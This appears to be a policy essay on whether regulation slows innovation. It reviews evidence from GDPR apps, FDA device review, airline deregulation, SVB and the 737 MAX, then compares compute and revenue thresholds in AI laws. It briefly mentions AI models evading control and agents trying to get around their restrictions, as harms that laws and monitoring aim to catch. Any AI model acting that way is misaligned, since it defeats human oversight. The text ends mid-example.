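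The standard cost model would miss much of this damage. A firm that stays at 49 employees never sets up a works council, so its compliance cost is zero, but it may have given up a new product to avoid having to set up a council.

The rules reduced only minor innovations. Firms still produced about as many inventions that other inventors later cited heavily, perhaps because only a big success justifies the paperwork. If AI developers respond similarly, a threshold is unlikely to stop a company with a breakthrough, but it might discourage a smaller company from making a slightly better model that would bring it under the law.

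### The missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law made about a third of existing apps disappear and cut the number of new ones by 47 percent.

The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. This suggests that developers couldn't predict which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged good apps along with bad ones. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the app market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, but they didn't try to value the added privacy.

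Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced a purge of outdated apps, the first on that scale since its store opened. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store hardly changed in spring 2018.

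This objection is strong against the claim about existing apps but weaker against the claim about new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. Still, the GDPR applies to anyone who handles EU residents' data, wherever they are based, so there were no unaffected apps to compare against. Launches might have fallen partly because both stores were already full of apps.

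Developers' accounts suggest that the law had a real but smaller effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true shares could be higher. Of those who made money from advertising, 38 percent reported lower revenue, a cost that would not appear in a count of paperwork.

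### Waiting for approval

Rules that require approval delay companies, and the first company to try something new often waits longest. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2016) studied high-risk medical devices that the FDA approved between 1977 and 2007. The first device of each kind spent 34 percent longer in review than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*, Stern estimated that this delay cost the first company $6.7 million, on top of the $94 million it takes to bring an average high-risk device to market. A company could therefore save money by letting a competitor go first.

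Stern found that the FDA's approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, though it would make sense to take longer over unfamiliar technology. Approval times fell when the agency published guidelines on what it expected from applicants. Much of the delay apparently came from companies and reviewers not knowing what an application should contain, which the FDA could fix without accepting less evidence of safety.

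Stern's comparison measures how long companies waited, but not how many devices they never built. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) comes closer to measuring that lost innovation by studying cases where the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device and not for others. The types with lighter rules attracted more new firms and more and better inventions. Small firms and those with little experience of regulation increased their output most. Because Rogers could compare these types with ones whose rules had not changed, the study is better evidence that approval rules can reduce innovation than the GDPR study is.

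Evidence from European device makers is thinner. Until 2026, the claim that delays under the EU's medical device law reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. One newer study is an economic model based on the fact that a patent runs from the day a company files for it, so a longer review leaves less time to sell the device without competition.

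AI developers have even less time. If a new model is ahead of its rivals for six months, a one-month review uses up a sixth of that lead, unless the rivals must also wait.

Most frontier AI laws so far require disclosure rather than approval. The closest evidence on the effects of disclosure rules comes from European firms that must publish their financial statements once they reach a certain size. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, found that this requirement reduced the number of innovating firms but not total spending on innovation. Publishing the statements gave away useful information, which hurt small innovators and helped their competitors, customers and suppliers. Safety plans reveal different information from financial statements, but the result is a good reason to let developers withhold trade secrets.

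### Porter's hypothesis

In the early 1990s, Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. For example, a factory that has to cut its solvent emissions might discover how to recycle the solvent and so spend less on it.

Economists have tested a weak and a strong version of the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is that regulation leads companies to innovate more, and the strong version is that those innovations also cover the cost of complying. The weak version can be true even if regulation costs a company money overall. For example, a factory might invent a cheaper filter and still be worse off than if it had needed no filter.

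*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviewed two decades of research and found fairly clear support for the weak version of the hypothesis but mixed evidence for the strong one. Ambec and Cohen (2013) still called the evidence conflicting, and the OECD has described it as inconclusive.

A larger review, Cohen and Tubb's *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018), combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. Some estimates were positive and others negative, but the most common result was no statistically significant effect on productivity or competitiveness. Positive effects were more common for countries and regions than for single firms. Cohen and Tubb thought this was consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, since strict rules might hurt existing companies at first and help the national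 economy later. The same pattern could also appear if new firms did well by replacing old ones.

The weak version matters for AI because a monitoring law would probably produce better monitoring tools. But that wouldn't show that the law had sped up AI development as a whole, since the engineers who built the tools might otherwise have improved the models.

### Which rules slow innovation

Rules with fixed costs are hardest on small companies. A reporting duty that costs $300,000 a year takes 0.06 percent of the revenue of a $500 million company and 30 percent of the revenue of a $1 million company. This may partly explain why small firms gained most when the FDA relaxed its rules. Exempting small companies solves the problem for most of them, but as the French firms showed, those just below the threshold then have a reason not to grow.

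Uncertainty about the rules adds a burden that officials can remove fairly easily. Over a third of the German app developers said they didn't know enough about the GDPR's details, and one removed several small apps because the legal situation was unclear. Clear instructions shortened reviews of medical devices. For drugs, the FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress introduced fees that paid for reviewers, according to Abiri. Review times therefore depend on staffing and deadlines as well as on how strict the standard is.

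Economists who favor Porter's hypothesis expect rules to do less harm if they require a result and leave the method to companies, because a company may find a cheaper method than the regulator would. That is plausible, but the studies of French firms, apps and medical devices don't test it, because the rules they cover differ in too many other ways.

Letting companies choose their methods can also create the uncertainty they complain about. The GDPR requires developers to protect data "by design and default" but doesn't specify how. A large company can ask its lawyers what this means, while a student with one app may give up. A regulator could state the result it wants and publish one method that it will always accept. The student could then copy that method, even if the large company chose to look for a better one.

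### Do AI rules slow AI development?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri uses much of this research to argue that countries don't have to give up AI safety rules in order to compete. He rejects what he calls the "low drag assumption", the belief that oversight slows AI development so much that nobody can afford it. (The name is confusing, since the people who hold this belief think the drag is high.)

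Abiri persuasively answers the claim that American developers must compete with unregulated Chinese ones. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release. But his best example also supports the worry that rules slow developers down. The Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months during its assessment, long enough for a leading developer to lose its lead. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once developers had standard documents to fill in. If so, much of the delay came from the rules being new.

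His evidence that good rules speed up innovation is weaker. Citing Cohen and Tubb, he says a review of 58 studies found that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". But Cohen and Tubb reviewed 103 publications, measured productivity and competitiveness rather than innovation, and usually found no significant effect.

Abiri also relies on the British financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets selected firms test new products under supervision. Firms that completed the tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which firms could take part, and promising firms attract investors anyway. A more careful study that he cites found that taking part increased funding by 15 percent. The sandbox is good evidence that a regulator can make a licensing system easier to use, but not that firms do better with licensing than without it.

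Some of the evidence Abiri cites about AI does not concern AI laws. IBM reported that new standards for tracking where data comes from cut the time it needed to approve outside data by 58 percent, but it adopted those standards voluntarily. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

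Abiri concedes that bad rules can do a lot of damage. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. The evidence from medical devices supports his view that the design of rules matters, but the French and FDA studies suggest that the amount of regulation matters too.

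None of Abiri's evidence identifies the causal effect of an AI law. The other causal studies here cover labor rules, privacy, medical devices and accounting, so they can support a prediction about frontier AI laws but don't measure what those laws have done.

Measuring whether AI rules slow innovation will be hard. Janßen and colleagues had millions of apps to study, but there are few frontier developers and they mostly sell the same models everywhere, which leaves almost no comparison group. Developers could provide more useful evidence by recording how many staff hours each duty took and how many days it delayed a release. Legislators could ask to see those records before accepting a company's claim that a law had slowed it down.

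## What happened when rules called burdensome were removed

Records of staff hours and delayed releases show how burdensome a rule is, but not whether it is necessary. The most direct way to find out is to repeal the rule and see whether the harm it addresses increases.

American governments have removed or loosened many rules after complaints about burden. The results were very different for airline fares, car inspections, mid-sized banks and aircraft certification.

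### Airline fares and routes

From 1938, a federal board decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Congress created the system partly out of concern for safety and partly to protect the airlines' finances. The board admitted few competitors. There were 16 major interstate airlines in 1938 and 10 in 1974, although new companies had applied 79 times to start flying.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and routes but left safety with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Supporters predicted more competition, lower fares and better service, and could cite cheaper flights within Texas and California, where the federal government did not control fares. Congress expected some airlines to fail and some small towns to lose flights, so it set up a subsidy for service to those towns. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market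 think tank, opponents predicted many more accidents because competition would pressure airlines to skimp on safety.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later examined a large sample of tickets. The table shows median round-trip fares from GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (2006), adjusted for inflation.

| Length of trip | 1980 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
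| All trips | $414 | $256 | −38% |
| More than 1,500 miles | $680 | $326 | −52% |
| 250 miles or less | $230 | $201 | −13% |

The average route had 2.2 competing airlines in 1980 and 3.5 in 2005. Passengers in the smallest markets gained least.

Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in fares to credit to the act. The price of flying a mile had been dropping since the early 1960s, when airlines introduced jets, and it did not drop noticeably faster after 1978. Some economists have estimated what fares the old board would have set by updating a version of its formula, and one such estimate put actual fares in 2004 about 30 percent below the regulated level. But the board's real method was more complicated than the formula, and nobody knows how it would have changed over 26 years. GAO's *Deregulation* (1985) had already reported that the changes matched what economists had expected,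 but that too much else had happened for the auditors to measure cause and effect.

The old rules had also helped the airlines. Profits were fairly stable under regulation and swung widely afterwards, and airlines filed for bankruptcy 162 times between 1978 and the mid-2000s. When United and US Airways ended their pension plans, workers and retirees lost more than $5 billion in promised benefits. If the purpose of the controls was to protect airlines from competition, they weren't red tape, even though they left most passengers worse off.

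The prediction about accidents was wrong, at least for the first decade. Rose's 1991 review, *Fear of Flying?*, found that large airlines had 54 percent fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Flying had been getting safer for decades, so that drop alone proves little. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the trend from 1955 to 1977, which is a better comparison. They were slightly above the trend from 1987 to 1990, which could have been chance.

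Crashes caused by broken equipment fell by 71 percent, more than accidents overall. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, such crashes should have become more common.

The opponents' reasoning was plausible, though. Rose found in earlier work that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its rate of fatal accidents the next year was more than 15 percent lower. The link was strongest at small and mid-sized airlines. On new airlines that started flying jets after 1978, the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 870,000, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But the figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal crashes, each at a different one of the 19 airlines.

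Deregulation also changed safety outside the airlines. In some small towns, commuter planes replaced jets. Rose reports estimates of 0.87 deaths per million trips on the larger commuter airlines and 0.60 on jets. Driving the same routes killed about two people per million trips, so a traveler who switched from a car to a commuter plane was safer, a benefit that counts of plane crashes don't include.

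More than three decades later, Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, found "little reason to second-guess airline deregulation". Congress secured most of the benefit of cheaper flights by repealing economic rules while keeping safety certification. "Airline regulation" was too broad a category to call burdensome or necessary as a whole, and so is "AI regulation". A single AI statute can require incident reports, audits and a licensing fee, and a legislature can drop one of these and keep the others.

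### Car inspections in New Jersey

New Jersey stopped inspecting cars for mechanical defects in August 2010. It continued to test their emissions, and police could still ticket drivers for some defects. The state expected to save about $12 million a year.

Claims Journal's *No Rise in New Jersey Crashes Despite End of DMV Safety Inspections* (2014) reports that vehicle malfunctions accounted for roughly 2 percent of accidents both before and after the state ended the inspections. Many people had predicted that dropping the required brake checks would cause crashes, and garages, which usually earn money from inspections, were among the most confident.

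Hoagland and Woolley (2018) tested the prediction more carefully in *It's No Accident*. They used federal records of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015, which note whether a mechanical failure contributed. They sorted vehicles by state of registration, because a New Jersey car with bad brakes can crash in Pennsylvania.

They also needed to estimate what would have happened if the inspections had continued. No single neighboring state had followed the same path as New Jersey, so they built a "synthetic" New Jersey, a weighted average of states that still required inspections. They chose the weights so that it resembled the real New Jersey before the repeal. For yearly deaths involving car failure, the weights were about 41 percent Massachusetts, 32 percent Virginia and 26 percent Rhode Island, with a very small share for Louisiana. If inspections had been saving lives, the real state should have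 done worse than the synthetic one after the repeal.

Ending car inspections in New Jersey didn't increase deaths from car failure. Deaths were slightly lower than the estimate for a New Jersey that had kept inspections, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Hoagland and Woolley then repeated the analysis as if each of the other states had ended its inspections in the same year, and New Jersey's result was well within the range of results for these imaginary repeals. Simpler comparisons with neighboring states didn't show an increase either.

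The repeal may still have had an effect that the study couldn't detect. The study covers only fatal crashes, so it would miss an increase in crashes that caused only injuries or property damage. It also includes few crashes involving mechanical failure. The data contain roughly 10,500 fatal crashes involving New Jersey vehicles before the repeal, or about 1,000 a year. If 3 percent involved a mechanical failure, as they do nationally, that makes 30 a year. A 10 percent increase would add three crashes a year, while chance alone typically moves a count of 30 up or down by five or six. Several estimates in the appendix also show total traffic deaths rising some time after the repeal. Deaths from car failure mostly didn't rise, which suggests another cause, unless police often miss the role of a worn part in a crash.

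A small undetected effect might not justify the rule. Suppose a state's inspections cost drivers and taxpayers $60 million a year and prevent three deaths. That is $20 million per life, and the state could probably save more lives by spending the money on catching drunk drivers. The inspections would then be an excessive burden even though they prevented some deaths.

Hoagland and Woolley cite earlier research suggesting that vehicle inspections reduced deaths until the late 1970s. They think cars have since become too reliable for inspections to matter much. If they are right, the inspection requirement was what Bozeman calls a good rule gone bad, and the fact that it was meant to improve safety did not show that it still did.

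### The 2018 banking law and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed relaxed many of its requirements for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Supporters of the higher threshold argued that the failure of a bank under $250 billion was less likely to endanger the financial system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023).

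Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It had bought bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, the day after it announced that it had sold some of them and needed new capital, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Its managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but California's regulator closed the bank before that could happen. The government then guaranteed all of the bank's deposits to keep the panic from spreading, which is evidence against the prediction that a bank of this size posed little danger to others.

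Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of what had gone wrong, including its own part in the failure. It calculated how SVB would have done under the rules that existed before 2018. One of them, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough assets it can sell quickly to cover the cash it would lose in 30 days of heavy withdrawals. SVB would have had about 91 percent of the required amount in December 2022, a shortfall of roughly $8 billion, and 83 percent in February 2023, a shortfall of about $14 billion. SVB would have passed the reduced version of this rule that it was due to face later in 2023.

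The earlier rules would also have made SVB subtract $1.9 billion of unrealized bond losses from its capital. They would have required its first official stress test in 2020, while the new schedule delayed it until 2024.

These figures show that the law removed a warning, but not that the old rules would have saved the bank. A shortfall of $14 billion at 83 percent implies that the rule assumed withdrawals of about $80 billion over 30 days. SVB's customers tried to withdraw around $140 billion in two days, so even a bank that exactly met the old requirement would have run out of money. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* acknowledges that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but says they would have made SVB more resilient.

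The old rules could also have helped by making SVB's managers fix its problems sooner. SVB might have raised money in 2021, when nobody was worried, or stayed smaller to avoid the rules. The Fed acknowledged that it couldn't tell what SVB would have done.

Critics of the review blame other causes. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the Fed's decision to blame the 2018 law and points to inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases. The Congressional Research Service reported an argument that ordinary supervision, which covers every bank, was more likely to reveal SVB's problems than the special standards for large banks. Some of those standards were also designed for the wrong danger. The Fed's severe stress test in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, but SVB lost money because they rose.

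Silicon Valley Bank's managers deserve much of the blame for its failure, which the Federal Reserve (2023) called "a textbook case of mismanagement". SVB failed its own liquidity tests, dropped its protection against rising interest rates, and changed its assumptions so that its risks looked smaller. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022.

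The effort to reduce burden may share the blame with the supervisors. In those years, Fed policy put more emphasis on reducing the burden on banks and required supervisors to produce more proof before acting. The Fed concluded that this sometimes made staff slower and more reluctant to press a bank. Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023) also reports that the number of supervisors fell by 3 percent while banks' assets grew by 37 percent. A government can therefore weaken a rule without repealing it, by having fewer people enforce it and requiring more proof before they act. The officials behind the review wanted tougher rules, so they had some reason to favor this explanation, but they were also admitting to failures by their own institution.

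### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying that an aircraft meets its safety standards. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but in 2005 it adopted a system that let approved companies choose them. Supporters expected this to speed up approvals and give FAA engineers more time for the riskiest parts of a design. The safety standards stayed in force, but the FAA gave up some of its own checking.

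Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a fault in the software within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the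 employees in this role who responded reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

Not everyone blamed delegation. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective, although it recommended improvements. Indonesian investigators found maintenance and crew errors as well as design errors. An FAA engineer who relied on Boeing's four-second assumption might also have approved the software.

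Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but tightened the rules. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the people a company chooses for this work, and companies must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. Supervisors who interfere with the work can face fines. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the approval of a critical feature. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

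The case shows that a safety standard can lose much of its value if the people checking compliance work for the company and the regulator can't see what they know, though it doesn't show that government engineers must check everything. This risk matters for AI because developers do most of the testing of their own models.

### Which repeals people remember

Two of these four changes preceded disasters, but that isn't evidence that half of all deregulation ends badly, because people remember the rules that a government loosened before a disaster. After a bank fails or a plane crashes, officials spend months tracing the causes and are likely to find a relaxed rule. Repeals that do no harm don't prompt such investigations. Few people outside Washington, D.C., and Mississippi noticed when those places ended their car inspections, in 2009 and 2015 respectively.

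Judging repeal by the cases people remember can also make it look safer than it is. If ending inspections had caused three more deaths a year, those deaths would have been scattered across different roads and days, and no one could have said which crashes an inspection would have prevented. A fair test would start with a list of repeals drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. Four well-known cases can illustrate how repeal succeeds or fails, but they cannot establish how often it does either.

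Other things change at the same time as the rule. Air traffic controllers went on strike three years after airline deregulation. The year before New Jersey ended its inspections, the federal government paid people to trade in old cars, which might have hidden an increase in crashes. Hoagland and Woolley argue that it didn't, because New Jersey drivers didn't buy more new cars under the program than drivers in the comparison states. SVB failed after interest rates rose unusually fast. If rates had stayed low for another ten years, people might now cite the 2018 law as a standard example of a harmless repeal.

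Comparing many places is the best way to estimate the effect of changing a rule, so the New Jersey study is more convincing than the review of SVB. Hoagland and Woolley compared one state that changed its rule with about 15 that didn't. The Fed had only one bank to study, and had to calculate how that bank would have looked under rules it never faced.

### Rare and irreversible harms

Repeal is a much weaker test of whether a rule works when the harm is rare, because ten years without a disaster are almost no evidence either way, as in the break-even example. Someone looking back after a decade would probably see a costly rule, a repeal and no harm, and might wrongly conclude that the rule had been useless. If a disaster did happen, critics of the repeal would be just as sure they were right, though it might have happened with the rule in place.

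Economists have trouble judging airline safety from accident counts, even with thousands of flights a day. Rose notes that one additional crash in five years can enormously increase a typical airline's accident rate. With only a few frontier developers, a legislature would learn even less from a count of AI catastrophes.

The risk of such an experiment also depends on whether a government can undo it. New Jersey could have restarted its inspections if crashes had increased, and Congress could have brought back fare controls, so those repeals were risky only until someone noticed a problem. But Congress's 2020 law came too late for the passengers on the two flights. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause harms that are "potentially irreversible". For example, a developer that publishes a model's files can't recall the copies if the model turns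 out to help people make weapons. A rule against that kind of harm is a poor candidate for an experimental repeal, even if it may well be useless.

Someone could use this argument to defend any rule, however silly, by saying that it might prevent a catastrophe and that nobody dares to find out. A rule's defenders should at least be able to explain how it would prevent the catastrophe and which steps in that explanation they could check. If a rule requires sending officials the same incident report twice, a government could drop the second copy for a year and see whether officials missed anything, even when the incidents are serious.

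For more important duties, an assessor can look for signs that come before a disaster. One study that Rose reviews did this for airline maintenance, using the histories of 42 jet engines. After deregulation, airlines waited longer between visits to the repair shop, but the engines were no more likely to shut down, so the more frequent visits had probably been unnecessary. There were early signs in the other cases too. SVB was failing its own liquidity tests, and a Boeing pilot had struggled in the simulator. An assessor of AI rules could compare how often agents try to get around their restrictions before and after a monitoring rule changes.

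Early signs help only if someone outside the company can see them. The FAA didn't know about the simulator test. The Fed could calculate SVB's shortfall because the bank still had to file monthly liquidity reports after the changes. A legislature that wants to learn from repealing AI rules should therefore be slowest to repeal the ones that require reporting. If it drops a reporting duty and then hears of fewer incidents, it can't tell whether fewer happened or fewer were reported.

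## How duties are tied to capability

Capability-scaled governance is the principle that an AI developer's duties should increase with what its systems can do. It is one way to treat a student who trains a small model on a laptop differently from a company that spends billions of dollars training a model. A yearly outside audit might be sensible for the company but would be absurd for the student.

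A statute that referred only to "capable" models would leave developers guessing whether it covered them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a vague definition leads some companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it by accident. Legislators therefore use thresholds, which place extra duties on developers when some quantity is above a fixed value.

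### From a harm to a duty

Tying duties to capability takes five steps:

1. Choose the harm that the law should prevent.
2. Choose a quantity that predicts the harm.
3. Set the value of that quantity at which the law starts to apply.
4. Attach duties to the developers or models above that value.
5. Revise the quantity or the value as the technology changes.

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent AI-assisted attacks on power grids. It could test how often a model breaks into a copy of a grid operator's network, and make developers restrict access to any model that succeeds in more than half of its attempts. If grid operators later improved their defenses, the legislature could switch to a harder test.

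The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, defines the harm narrowly. It concerns single incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If the model only repeats information that people can easily find elsewhere, the resulting risk doesn't count.

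Most laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to predict harm. The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Either proxy can fail, because a developer might train a dangerous model with little compute, or guard a very capable model so well that it poses little risk.

The threshold can be fixed or can move with the technology. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado writes that the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Maldonado favors a moving definition because it would limit the strictest rules to a few models. A moving definition makes sense if the main danger is that nobody yet knows what the newest models can do. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still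 dangerous after a better one comes out, so a fixed threshold suits that danger better.

### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the cost of making the model, the model itself or its impact. Other areas of law use all four. American employers with ten or fewer workers don't have to keep certain injury records. Factories need a particular air pollution permit if they could emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of factory. Children's products can't contain more than 100 parts per million of lead, and the EU has special rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

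To choose among them, Bommasani and colleagues suggest considering when the quantity becomes known, how well people can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies these questions to one AI example of each kind.

| What the threshold measures | When the developer knows it | How well people can measure it | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its revenue | Before training | Well | Yes, if they can see its accounts |
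| Cost, such as training compute | Approximately, before training | Fairly well | Only if they can monitor the computers |
| The model, such as its score on a hacking test | After training | Poorly, because experts disagree about the tests | Yes, if they can run the model |
| Impact, such as the number of business users | After release | Well for a paid service, poorly if anyone can download the model | Sometimes |

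The measurements most closely tied to the harm are available last. If a legislature wants developers to protect a model's files during training, it can't make that duty depend on a test they run after training. It could use training compute to decide which developers must protect their files, and the test results to decide which must restrict access after release.

Without outside checks, developers may decide for themselves that a law doesn't cover them. Bommasani and colleagues say this can lead to widespread "null compliance" and cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning.

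They advise against general measures of a developer's size, such as its number of employees. Small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a measure of size could cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Cravath (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since raised $7.4 billion in its first fundraising round, at a valuation of more than $50 billion. A threshold based on the company's wealth would therefore have applied to it only after it had built its influential models.

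Bommasani and colleagues also conclude that lawmakers shouldn't base thresholds on training compute alone. They think it may work best as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. Thresholds based on risk tests or observed impact match the purpose of safety rules more directly, but nobody has settled which tests are trustworthy enough.

### The numbers in the laws

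The main laws and proposals all use training compute as their first criterion. The table shows what triggers the duties in each and who can change those triggers. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | The European Commission can change the threshold |
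| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Yearly reassessment |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The legislature has already amended it once |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in California | The legislature can amend it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 FLOP | "Large" and "very large" developers, by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | The Commerce Department can raise the thresholds but not lower them |
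| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Also more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | A government agency reviews them at least yearly |

The last row comes from the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the basis of its draft federal bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, so the bill isn't final.

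The AI Act treats 10^25 FLOP as a presumption, so a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the training data, scores on capability tests, and reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

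The American laws and bills in the table have no comparable way to cover a capable model that falls below the compute threshold. New York's law originally covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at much lower cost, but the state removed that provision in March 2026, according to Maldonado. Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

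A law's coverage also depends on whether it joins two conditions with "and" or "or". In May 2024, California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, *or* with enough computing power that developers could expect similar performance. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, this version would have covered cheaper models as training methods improved. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *and* at a cost of more than $100 million, so it would have stopped covering some models as computing became cheaper.

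To count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must have both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent $6 billion but hadn't started selling anything would not be "large", even if it had the most powerful model in the world. Anthropic's framework requires a developer to meet only one of its financial thresholds, so it would cover that laboratory if it had spent more than $1 billion in a year.

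The money triggers protect small companies, but neither measures danger. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that tying coverage to AI spending would spare "smaller innovators" from unnecessary red tape, according to a press release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's author. Counting only AI spending also excludes retailers experimenting with AI.

### Changing the numbers

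Compute thresholds go out of date in two ways. As computing becomes cheaper, more developers cross them with ordinary models. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given capability with less computing power, so dangerous models may stay below the thresholds.

When the Biden administration first used 10^26 FLOP of training compute as a threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

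That growth is less alarming than it looks, because one company can train several of the 200 models. If ten large companies trained 150 of them and smaller companies trained the rest, California's strictest duties would still apply only to the large companies. Assessing every model would add to their costs, but they could use the same safety framework and many of the same staff.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a threshold that is too high is harder to fix than one that is too low. The bill requires the Commerce Department to set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking into account better algorithms and hardware. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, the threshold would have to fall to cover them. But the bill only authorizes the department to raise thresholds, so Congress would have to pass another law.

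Even increases to the thresholds would be slow. The department would review them at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Another federal bill would give the department even less freedom. Under that bill, Biometric Update reports, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it.

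The Institute for Law & AI's paper notes that agencies have more expertise and can update a definition more easily, but a definition set by statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. A law can combine these advantages by setting a general definition and letting an agency fill in the numbers.

### One model under every rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. In the past year it had $300 million in AI revenue and spent $1.2 billion on AI research. Over 36 months its revenue was $450 million and its AI spending $2.2 billion. It then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

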